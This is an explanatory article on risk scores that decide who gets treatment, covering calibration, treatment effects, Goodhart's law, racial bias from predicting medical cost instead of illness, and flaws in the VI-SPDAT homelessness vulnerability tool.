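# When risk scores decide who is treated: proxy targets, outcomes changed by treatment, and harm to subgroups

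## What is a risk score, and how does it come to decide who is treated?

A risk score is a number, usually an estimated probability, that predicts an outcome for one person from recorded characteristics. Doctors use them to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. Judges in much of the United States see a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Schools in Wisconsin score pupils on their chance of dropping out, and many American cities have ranked homeless people for housing with the VI-SPDAT, an interview that produces a vulnerability score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects these and other cases, and observes that developers test most such systems for predictive accuracy, but nobody has to show that the people scored end up better off.

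In each setting, somebody acts on the score. Treatment here means any of these actions, whether it is providing a drug, a care programme, a flat, tutoring or supervision. Even when a score predicts its outcome accurately, people who use it can treat the wrong people because of what exactly the score predicts and what the treatment does.

### From past records to a cut-off

To build a score, researchers start with people whose outcome they already know. For a heart score they take adults who had no heart disease on some date, note what the records held on that date (call it X), and follow them for ten years to see who had a heart attack or stroke (Y = 1) and who did not (Y = 0). They then fit a formula that turns X into a probability. A common choice is logistic regression,

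R(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …))),

where the fitting procedure picks the weights b that make the outcomes in the records as probable as possible. Finally they try the formula on people who played no part in the fitting.

Researchers fitted the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, for example, to 25 data sets with over 3 million people and checked them on another 21 data sets of similar total size (*Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*). The basic version uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, body mass index, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person already takes drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol (*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*). The weights on these inputs describe who tends to fall ill, but a doctor cannot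 use them to predict how much a patient's risk would change if the patient changed one of the inputs. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* makes this point about risk models in general.

A score becomes a decision when somebody adds a cut-off. The resulting rule, called a threshold policy, treats everyone whose score R(x) is above the cut-off t. The cut-off may come from a budget (if there are 200 places, the 200 people with the highest scores are treated) or from weighing the harm of treating someone needlessly against the harm of missing someone who needs treatment. Under *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), doctors offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to people whose ten-year risk on a score called QRISK3 is 10% or more. The American guideline of 2026 uses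 a different score, PREVENT, and lower cut-offs. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* says a statin is reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient, recommended from 5%, and recommended at high intensity from 10%.

Those percentages mean little unless we know which score produced them. PREVENT's estimates run about 40–50% below those of its predecessor, the Pooled Cohort Equations, so keeping the old cut-offs would have excluded many people whom doctors used to treat. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) gives that as one reason for the lower cut-offs. Another is that statins did more good than harm in trials whose participants had ten-year event rates of 3% or more. The new guideline also lets doctors consider a statin for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose thirty-year risk is 10% or more. According to the American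 College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), these changes together make nearly 25 million more people eligible for statin consideration. Among American adults who don't have atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and take no lipid-lowering drug, 41% are now eligible, up from 26% under the 2018 guideline.

Few of these rules are automatic. NICE, for example, warns doctors not to refuse a statin just because a score is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for the drug or the score may understate the risk. But the cut-off still determines who is offered treatment by default.

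A high score can also be a reason to withhold treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) contrast the statin rule with its opposite, in which clinicians may keep a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good prognosis, as with ventilators in a pandemic. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use a prognostic index called the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly anyway. Patients wrongly miss out on statins when the score understates their risk, and on ventilators when it makes their prognosis look worse than it is. The score alone is not enough to decide which use is right. Liu and colleagues point out that American courts use the same prediction to recommend jail before trial and to recommend supervised release, which in some places means an ankle monitor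 and in others a counsellor.

### Ranking people, and getting the level right

Two properties sum up how well a score predicts, and an example with ten people can show both. Suppose a score gives five of them a risk of 20% and the other five a risk of 60%. Over the following years, one person in the low-risk group and three in the high-risk group fall ill.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect here because 20% of the low group and 60% of the high group fell ill, as predicted. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that someone who has the outcome scores above someone who does not, counting ties as half. Four people fell ill and six stayed well, which makes 24 pairs of one ill and one well person. The ill person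 has the higher score in 12 pairs, the lower score in 2, and the same score in 10. The AUC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

If every score were halved, to 10% and 30%, the ten people would stay in the same order and the AUC would still be 0.71, but the scores would predict two illnesses where four occurred. A clinic that treats everyone above 50% would treat five people using the original scores and nobody using the halved ones. If all ten people were instead given a score of 40%, the score would be perfectly calibrated again, because four in ten did fall ill, but it could not be used to rank them.

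The same split between discrimination and calibration appears in real data. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compares three heart scores on about 79,500 adults in China, using a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time. Among men, the three scores ranked people almost equally well, at 0.675 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.685 for each of the other two. But the Pooled Cohort Equations overstated the men's ten-year risk by 35%, and PREVENT understated it by 29%. If the same treatment cut-off had been used for every score, the choice of score would have greatly changed how many men got a statin, and the AUCs alone would not have shown this. In data representative of the United States, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found that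 PREVENT beat the older equations on both discrimination and calibration. Calibration depends on both the score and the population, so a score that is well calibrated in one country may be poorly calibrated in another.

### Four quantities that go by the name of risk

AUC and calibration both compare the score with what happened. Someone deciding on a treatment needs to know what would happen, with it and without it. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes: Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) the outcome the same person would have without it. Nobody ever observes both for one person, so all that data can offer is averages over people who share the same recorded characteristics X. Writing E for an average, there are four that people easily confuse:

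- E[Y | X], the risk under current care: how often the outcome occurs when people go on getting whatever treatment they got in the records.
- E[Y(0) | X], the untreated risk.
- E[Y(1) | X], the risk with the treatment.
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE: the average difference the treatment makes. If Y = 1 is something bad, a negative CATE is a benefit.

The first of these is a blend of the next two. Suppose a share s of the people with characteristics X got the treatment, and that nothing else bearing on the outcome influenced who did. Then

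E[Y | X] = (1 − s) · E[Y(0) | X] + s · E[Y(1) | X].

Three invented groups of 100 people show how far the quantities can diverge.

| Group | Untreated risk | Risk with treatment | Share treated in the records | Risk under current care | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 15% | 80% | 18% | 15 points |
| B | 25% | 22% | none | 25% | 3 points |
| C | 40% | 38% | 50% | 39% | 2 points |

Suppose there is money to treat two of the groups. A perfectly calibrated score fitted to the records ranks C first and B second, and treating those two prevents 5 illnesses compared with treating nobody. Ranking by untreated risk picks C and A and prevents 17, while ranking by benefit picks A and B and prevents 18. Liu and colleagues allow that an agency may want to put the people in greatest need first, even if they gain less, rather than prevent the most illness. They ask only that the agency make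 this choice openly.

The blending formula holds only if no hidden factor influenced both treatment and outcome. Such a factor causes confounding, which means that the association between treatment and outcome differs from the treatment's effect. For example, a judge may detain a defendant partly because of his demeanour, which no database records. If demeanour is also related to whether defendants offend again, comparing detained with released defendants will give a misleading estimate of detention's effect. A second problem is that nobody in group B was treated, so that group's 22% and its 3 points of benefit cannot be estimated from the records alone. Estimating them would require a trial, or an assumption that B responds like some other group.

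Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Treatment Drop-in* that treating people with high scores assumes the score is their risk without treatment. Most scores estimate something else. Liu and colleagues find that developers more often fit E[Y | X] to all the past data without modelling who received which treatment. QRISK3, which van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) discuss in *The risks of risk assessment*, is a partial example. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so a low score may describe people who stayed well because a doctor prescribed them a statin in year three.

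"A patient's risk" can also mean different things when treatment may start after the prediction. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, list four: the risk of the event whatever treatment follows; the risk of the event or the treatment, whichever comes first; the risk of the event before any treatment, such as dying on the waiting list for a liver; and the risk of the event if treatment never started. They argue that only the last can inform the decision to start treatment. The other three depend on how readily the doctors in the records treated people, so they are inaccurate where doctors treat more or less readily.

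### Goodhart's law

Economists met a similar problem when they used past statistical patterns to steer the economy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on its earlier relations with other economic quantities, but those relations broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked as a humorous aside that any pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became Goodhart's law, which most people now know in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi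 and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as would happen if a basketball team drafted players on height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)). In the extremal variant, selection reaches values so unusual that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own action changes the relation, as when a wind farm is large enough to alter the wind speeds that justified building it. In the adversarial variant, other people act on the measure for their own ends, like the cobra breeders of colonial legend who raised snakes to collect the bounty on dead ones.

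All four can arise when a score allocates treatment, but some matter more than others. The regressional effect is always present. Suppose the measure is M = G + error, where G is the goal. If both parts follow bell curves with equal spread, someone 10 points above average on M is on average only 5 points above average on G. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because correcting for it lowers every high estimate without changing the order of people, so a clinic with 200 places would still pick the same 200. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage is worse when large errors are common enough (technically, when the error has a fatter tail than the goal). Among the top scorers, a higher M can then go with a lower G. By their rough rule for such cases, safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation between measure and goal of 0.99995.

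The extremal effect is a risk when the cut-off falls among people for whom the records contain few examples, or when an agency uses a score on a new population. The adversarial effect requires inputs that someone can manipulate. A blood test is hard to manipulate, but the VI-SPDAT is an hour-long conversation with a caseworker, and an applicant who learns which answers raise the score has a reason to give them.

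The causal effect is the hardest to avoid, because the purpose of treatment is to change the outcome that the score predicts. It can occur even when nobody cheats and no patient is unusual. Manheim and Garrabrant add that it can occur even when the decision-maker understands the situation correctly, because the action itself changes the relation between the score and the outcome.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

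Some decisions can do without a treatment effect altogether. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, tell a parable of two policymakers. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance; the other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs only the chance of rain. With D for the decision, Y for the outcome and u for the payoff, their formula reads

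du/dD = ∂u/∂D + (∂u/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂D).

The first term is the direct value of acting. An umbrella's direct value depends on how much it rains, so evaluating this term requires predicting Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂D, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and the problem is purely predictive. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂u/∂D is zero and the problem is purely causal.

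The researchers' worked example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs around $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery, so it is wasted on someone who dies soon after. They fitted a mortality score to 65,395 Medicare patients who had the operation in 2010 and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 44% of those in the top 1% of predicted risk. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients averted 10,512 futile procedures a year and freed $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

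For this to be an umbrella problem, the operation must not change who dies, which is partly why Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month. The patients most likely to die must also not be the ones who would benefit most from surgery. The researchers checked this indirectly and found that doctor's visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections, all signs of how much a patient might benefit, hardly varied with predicted mortality. This is a sensible check, but it concerns treatment effects, so even the textbook example of pure prediction depends on some causal knowledge.

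Doctors prescribe statins to change Y, whereas carrying an umbrella does not change whether it rains. Ranking patients by risk still matches ranking them by benefit if the drug removes the same fraction of everyone's untreated risk. If that fraction were a quarter, a person at 20% would see their risk fall by 5 percentage points and a person at 8% would see it fall by 2. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect roughly this pattern for cholesterol drugs, with some benefit for everyone and more for those at high risk. Whether it holds for housing, tutoring or supervised release has to be tested separately for each.

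Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond to an article which held that non-causal prediction models may be futile or actively harmful. They call that conclusion overstated, because a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate a person's chance of an outcome, not to establish what would change it. They are right about that purpose. An estimate is enough for telling a patient what to expect or planning how many beds a ward will need. The dispute matters only when somebody uses the estimate to decide who gets a treatment that alters the outcome.

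There, a ranking by score can differ from a ranking by the quantity of interest for three reasons. First, the outcome in the records may be a proxy target, which stands in for the outcome that matters. American health systems, for example, used predicted medical costs to decide who was sick enough for extra care. Second, treatment changes the outcome, so the risks in the records reflect past treatment and will change again with new treatment. Some scores are self-fulfilling, meaning that they rank people as well as before or better once they guide treatment. Third, the people at highest risk may gain little from the treatment, like group C in the table, which had the highest risk on every measure but benefited least.

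## What goes wrong when the score predicts a stand-in for what matters?

A hospital that wants to give extra care to its sickest patients has to judge sickness from what it records, such as bills, diagnoses and test results. The people who build the score pick one of these for it to predict, and the one they pick is called a proxy target. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome that a score learns to predict a label. They call the decision about which outcome to use label choice, and they call systematic error in the label label bias. Some proxies do little harm. The harm depends a lot on whether the differences between the proxy and the goal are random, whether a few of them are enormous, and whether they are larger for some groups than for others.

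### Goal plus discrepancy

The measure M is again the goal G plus an error e, here called the discrepancy: M = G + e. In a hospital, G might be a patient's need for care and M the cost of the care they get. To separate the effect of using a proxy from errors in predicting M, suppose the score predicts M perfectly.

If G and e are independent, both follow bell curves, and e averages zero, then people who share a recorded value m have an average need of

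E[G | M = m] = μ + r · (m − μ), where r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

and μ is the average need in the population. With equal spreads, r is ½, which gives the halving described earlier, and the correlation between measure and goal, which equals √r, is 0.71. An agency that takes the top 1% on M then gets people whose need is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.7 if it could rank them on G itself. That is a real loss, but a stricter cut-off still finds people in greater need. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G among the selected people does fade towards zero in this case as selection tightens, but extremely slowly.

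Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people have needs spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the records are exact except that a billing error adds 20 to the recorded needs of ten people chosen at random. Recorded and actual need still correlate at 0.82. If the agency has 109 places, it takes the ten people with billing errors and the 99 others whose needs are above 9, and the average need of the whole group is 9.1. If it has only ten places, it takes only the people with billing errors. Their average need is 5, the same as the agency would expect from choosing people at random.

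El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a similar reversal from a smooth distribution. They spread need evenly and give the discrepancy a power-law tail, in which the frequency of an error of size x falls off as x to the power −β. Huge errors are then far more common than under a bell curve. As the cut-off rises, the average need of the selected people climbs at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at the average for the whole population. The reason can be read from one formula. Among people with need g who clear a high cut-off m, the average measure is

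E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g) / (β − 2),

which is larger when g is smaller. People with little need clear a high cut-off only thanks to a large error, and under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. So they land above people with greater need who required less luck. If need has a power-law tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. M is an excellent guide to the very top when need has the heavier tail, and a perverse one when the errors do.

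All of this assumes that errors are independent of need. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which they are not. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of G, but their tails are heaviest where G is lowest. As selection tightens, the average G of the people selected falls without limit.

### A discrepancy that differs between groups

Small errors can also do harm if they all fall on one group. Suppose recorded cost equals need in group A but need minus 2 in group B, perhaps because people in B live further from a clinic and go less often. If a hospital admits everyone with a recorded cost of 8 or more, people in A get in with a need of at least 8, but people in B must have a need of at least 10. The hospital would turn away someone in B with a need of 9, whose recorded cost is 7, but admit someone in A with a need of 8.

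The hospital could not detect the problem from its cost data, because the score predicts cost exactly for both groups and ranks people perfectly within each. More records would not help, because the 2 points don't average out. The hospital can discover the problem only by obtaining a separate measure of need and comparing people from A and B who have the same score. If it finds the gap, it can lower the cut-off for B to 6 or, better, stop predicting cost.

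### Predicting cost to find the sick

The best-known real case of this problem is a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. By industry estimates, health systems apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the score, its inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records.

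The score uses a year of insurance claims (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race) to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for enrolment and asked the doctors of anyone above the 55th percentile to consider the programme.

The score predicted cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost almost the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, more severe kidney failure and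 anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier clinical studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, work and childcare that make it hard to attend appointments, and to strained relations between Black patients and the health system. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. A score that accurately predicts these costs will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

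The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many patients this affected. They compared white patients just above the enrolment cut-off with Black patients just below it, swapped them whenever the white patient was healthier, and repeated this until patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect the same rise from a corrected score, because the simulation uses how ill each patient turned out to be and only ever replaces white patients with Black patients.

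A second experiment gives a better idea of what a repair could do. The researchers trained three new scores on the same patients and inputs, again without race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the top 3% on each score among patients they had kept out of the training.

| Outcome the score predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
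|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but affected the scores' performance much less. Even an insurer that cares only about avoidable costs does almost as well predicting illness as predicting total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), and it does best by predicting avoidable costs directly.

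In the same data, tightening selection on predicted cost picked out patients who cost more but were barely sicker, though it did not backfire as it does in the power-law example. Patients in the top 3% of predicted cost had about 5.5 times the average cost and 3.5 times the average number of active conditions. In the top 1.3%, the share of patients actually in the programme, cost rose to about 7.7 times the average but the number of conditions only to 3.6 times. With the score trained on illness, the same tightening raised the number of conditions from 4.9 to 5.8 times the average.

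### Was cost the wrong target?

Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's health commissioner and its superintendent of financial services wrote to the company's chief executive, asking UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm does not discriminate by race or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that UnitedHealth, in its statement on the study's release, said the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost". In a longer version of the statement, in the AI Incident Database, the company added that the score is only one of many data elements.

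Obermeyer and colleagues don't dispute that the score forecast cost accurately, but they object that hospitals used it to measure illness. They grant that cost seemed a reasonable choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money. But studies show that such programmes save money by preventing medical crises and increase spending on primary care and help at home, and total cost combines both kinds of spending.

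The second point would matter if doctors corrected the score, but the hospital's records show that doctors and the programme's eligibility rules undid very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

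The manufacturer cooperated more than the public statement suggests. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to retrain the model on an index that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to include the change in a later version of the product. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports similar bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey, so the problem isn't limited to one hospital or vendor.

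A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the count only when a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) even though they were sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap was wider than the recorded 4.8 to 3.8. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines this problem for diabetes. A score trained on doctors' diagnoses will understate the risk of people who seldom see a doctor, even if it is perfectly calibrated to diagnoses. The researchers used a national survey that had given everyone a blood test, so they could count people as diabetic if either the test or a doctor had found the disease. Few hospitals have a measurement like this for everyone, including people who haven't sought care.

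Even if a score predicts illness well, the sickest patients may not gain the most from the programme. Health systems assume that they do, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, who did not test this assumption.

### Changing the inputs instead of the target

The care-management score was biased even though it left out race. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others that *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes at length, describes two kinds of algorithmic bias. According to the guide, predicting the wrong target is by far the more common kind, and a biased target produces a biased score whatever its inputs. If the target is right, including race and postcode can even make the score more accurate for everyone.

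The choice of inputs still matters when nobody can record the right outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding an input can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the goal. Courts, for instance, want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but can only train scores on whether police arrested similar defendants again. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but the first lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the second in a lightly policed one. Offences are more likely to lead to arrest in the first neighbourhood, so the first person has probably committed fewer of them and, if habits persist, will commit fewer in future. But because that person is also more likely to be caught again, a score that uses neighbourhood as an input raises their predicted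 risk when it should lower it.

The general condition is simple to write down. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the score and Z the candidate. If the best prediction of Y′ is linear in Z, then leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X),

that is, whenever, among people who are alike on X, Z goes up with the proxy and down with the goal, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the goal only by independent random noise, this cannot happen, and more information generally helps.

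Anyone can estimate the right-hand side from the records, but not the left-hand side, because it involves Y, which by assumption nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real data on 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate the offending, under a range of assumptions about how strongly neighbourhood influences it. In their theoretical model, dropping neighbourhood from the inputs helps if that influence is weak and hurts if it is strong. So a developer who has only a biased label cannot choose the inputs from the data alone. Someone has to make and defend a judgement about what causes arrests and what causes crime.

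### The VI-SPDAT: ranking homeless people by their answers

M was a bill in the hospital example, but for the VI-SPDAT it is the total of points given for a homeless person's answers to a caseworker's 35 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover matters such as emergency-room visits, drug use and mental health. The tool is meant to find the people who are most vulnerable without housing. The organisations OrgCode and Community Solutions launched it in 2013, and by 2015 more than a quarter of the roughly 400 local homelessness systems in the United States reported using it.

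The largest test of whether VI-SPDAT scores track vulnerability was a three-year project in Los Angeles. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023) linked 71,747 assessments to county records for the following two years. Researchers, homeless and formerly homeless people, caseworkers and officials together defined an adverse event as an emergency visit or stay in a county hospital, a psychiatric crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosed substance use disorder, or death. The VI-SPDAT's AUC for these events was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

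It also missed some groups more than others. The generalised false negative rate, E[1 − p | Y = 1], where p is the predicted probability, is the average shortfall in predicted risk among people who went on to have an adverse event. A higher value means that the tool overlooked more vulnerable people. The rate was 54% for white clients, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients. An investigation by the non-profit newsroom The Markup, published in the Los Angeles Times (2023), analysed raw scores from more than 130,000 surveys and also found that white people received scores in the neediest range more often than Black people, year after year.

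The CESTTRR team raised the AUC to 0.64 by reselecting and reweighting the questions, but the racial gaps remained. A further adjustment to close the gaps produced a 19-question version with an AUC of 0.60 and differences of less than 1 point. In the riskiest tenth of people on the new version, 57% had an adverse event, against 49% on the old one. A model with about 100 inputs, including people's past use of county services, reached an AUC of 0.83, which suggests that the interview format was the main limit on accuracy. All these figures rely on flawed county records. Bookings, for example, depend partly on where police patrol, so the team's measure of vulnerability also differs from actual vulnerability.

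Evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) cites one study in which the youth version predicted who would return to homelessness and another in which the version for single adults did not. At least three studies had found racial disparities by then. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025) reports that researchers were still finding limits to the reliability of this family of tools.

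Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, tried the remedy that the hospital case suggests. In August 2020 it replaced the VI-SPDAT with a score that uses administrative data to predict three outcomes over the next year: a jail stay, a psychiatric hospital stay, and four or more emergency-room visits. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. Under the VI-SPDAT, Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get into a housing programme. But Black clients scored lower on average (7.5 against 8.4), and a smaller share of them got in (14.5% against 17.6%). The new score ranked people very differently (its correlation with the VI-SPDAT was only 0.22) and gave Black clients slightly higher scores than white clients.

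After the change, programmes still enrolled a smaller share of Black clients (19.5%) than of white clients (23.3%). Among people whom the county ranked on the new score, the two groups were enrolled at about the same rate. The difference arose mainly among people with little data on record, for whom caseworkers use a backup questionnaire built from the old VI-SPDAT questions. White clients were twice as likely to get the questionnaire, and among those who took it, programmes enrolled 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. Only 399 people took it, and differences in eligibility, such as how long someone had been homeless, explain at least part of that gap. The pandemic also began in the middle of the study. Still, the overall gap did not clearly narrow after the county changed its target, because the score was only one of the things that determined who got housing.

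OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it wanted to retire the VI-SPDAT. OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* calls for a replacement designed with equity in mind and asks communities to keep using the tool for another year or two, since a sudden stop might bring local systems to a halt. In a later message, the company agreed with critics that it had never designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind, but said that whenever it had tried to include race or gender as a factor, advisers had warned that this would violate fair housing law. It also argued that the VI-SPDAT was meant for a quick first sorting before a full assessment, and that communities had treated a "Decision Assistance Tool" as if it made the decision. This resembles UnitedHealth's argument that its score was one element among many, and it has the same weakness. Whatever OrgCode had intended, VI-SPDAT scores strongly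 predicted who got housing in Allegheny County.

OrgCode stopped supporting the first two versions and promised to support the third only until 2022. Los Angeles was slower to change. Its homelessness agency did not start taking steps towards a fairer system until a year after the 2023 investigation, under pressure from local politicians, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024).

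### Answers that raise or lower the score

Applicants have a reason to give answers that raise their score, and a caseworker who wants to help can prompt them for those answers. How much this gaming adds to the discrepancy depends on who knows the rules, and the gaming increases once people learn what the score is for.

The Los Angeles researchers, however, mostly recorded concern about answers that make people look less vulnerable than they are. The questions ask about jail, drugs and mental illness, and answering a stranger frankly can feel risky. CESTTRR recommends that caseworkers wait until they have built some trust, ask the questions in private, and assure people that they won't be penalised for what they say. If Black and Latino clients had more reason to hold back, that would help explain why they scored too low, though the project did not isolate this cause. Of 45 service providers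 the team surveyed, 13% thought the VI-SPDAT worked very well for white clients, 6% for Black clients and 4% for Latino clients.

Administrative data remove the incentive to shade answers, but the rules around a score can distort it even when everyone is honest. In Allegheny County, a person who takes the backup questionnaire keeps the higher of the two scores. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores. If two unrelated scores are each spread evenly from 1 to 10, each averages 5.5, but the higher of the two averages 7.15. The rule protects people whose records are missing, as intended, but it also favours anyone who is measured twice, and those clients were disproportionately white.

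### Why institutions record proxies

Insurers already record every patient's costs in a common unit because they have to pay bills. Health has no such unit, so reducing it to a single number requires deciding how to weigh a failing kidney against depression. Once an industry has settled on a convenient label, it also uses that label to judge its products. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used health risk scores, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to predicting illness would have looked worse in that comparison.

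Homelessness agencies had less choice, because federal rules required them to use a standard assessment as a condition of funding. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) recounts that a 2015 government review named the VI-SPDAT as one way to comply, while acknowledging that the evidence for such tools was limited. The tool was free for anyone to download, and many agencies' software already included it. OrgCode says it built the first version for a campaign in which volunteers surveyed people on the streets, and never imagined that a whole region would use it to run its housing queue. Many public bodies have similarly little choice. Liu and colleagues note that agencies without the data or staff to build a score have to buy or borrow one, usually developed on a different population and sometimes for a different task.

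The methods these scores replaced had problems too. According to OrgCode, housing was allocated on a first-come, first-served basis, by luck, or as a reward for good behaviour. Despite its criticisms, the CESTTRR team thinks even the old VI-SPDAT may have been better than leaving the choice to caseworkers' impressions. A poor proxy can be better than no measure, so the case for replacing one depends on whether a better measure is feasible.

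It is often possible to predict something closer to what matters, but it takes more work. The Los Angeles project needed records from seven county agencies, two years of follow-up for every person, and many rounds of meetings to agree on what vulnerability means. Even then, it could choose only among outcomes that the county already recorded. A person who fell ill on the street and never reached a county hospital could still appear in the data as having had no bad outcome.

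## What does past treatment do to the risks a score learns?

A risk score can be misleading before anyone uses it, even if the hospital trains it on the outcome it cares about, such as death, instead of a proxy. Doctors were already treating the patients in the training records, so a patient whom treatment saved appears there as a survivor, just like a patient who was never in danger.

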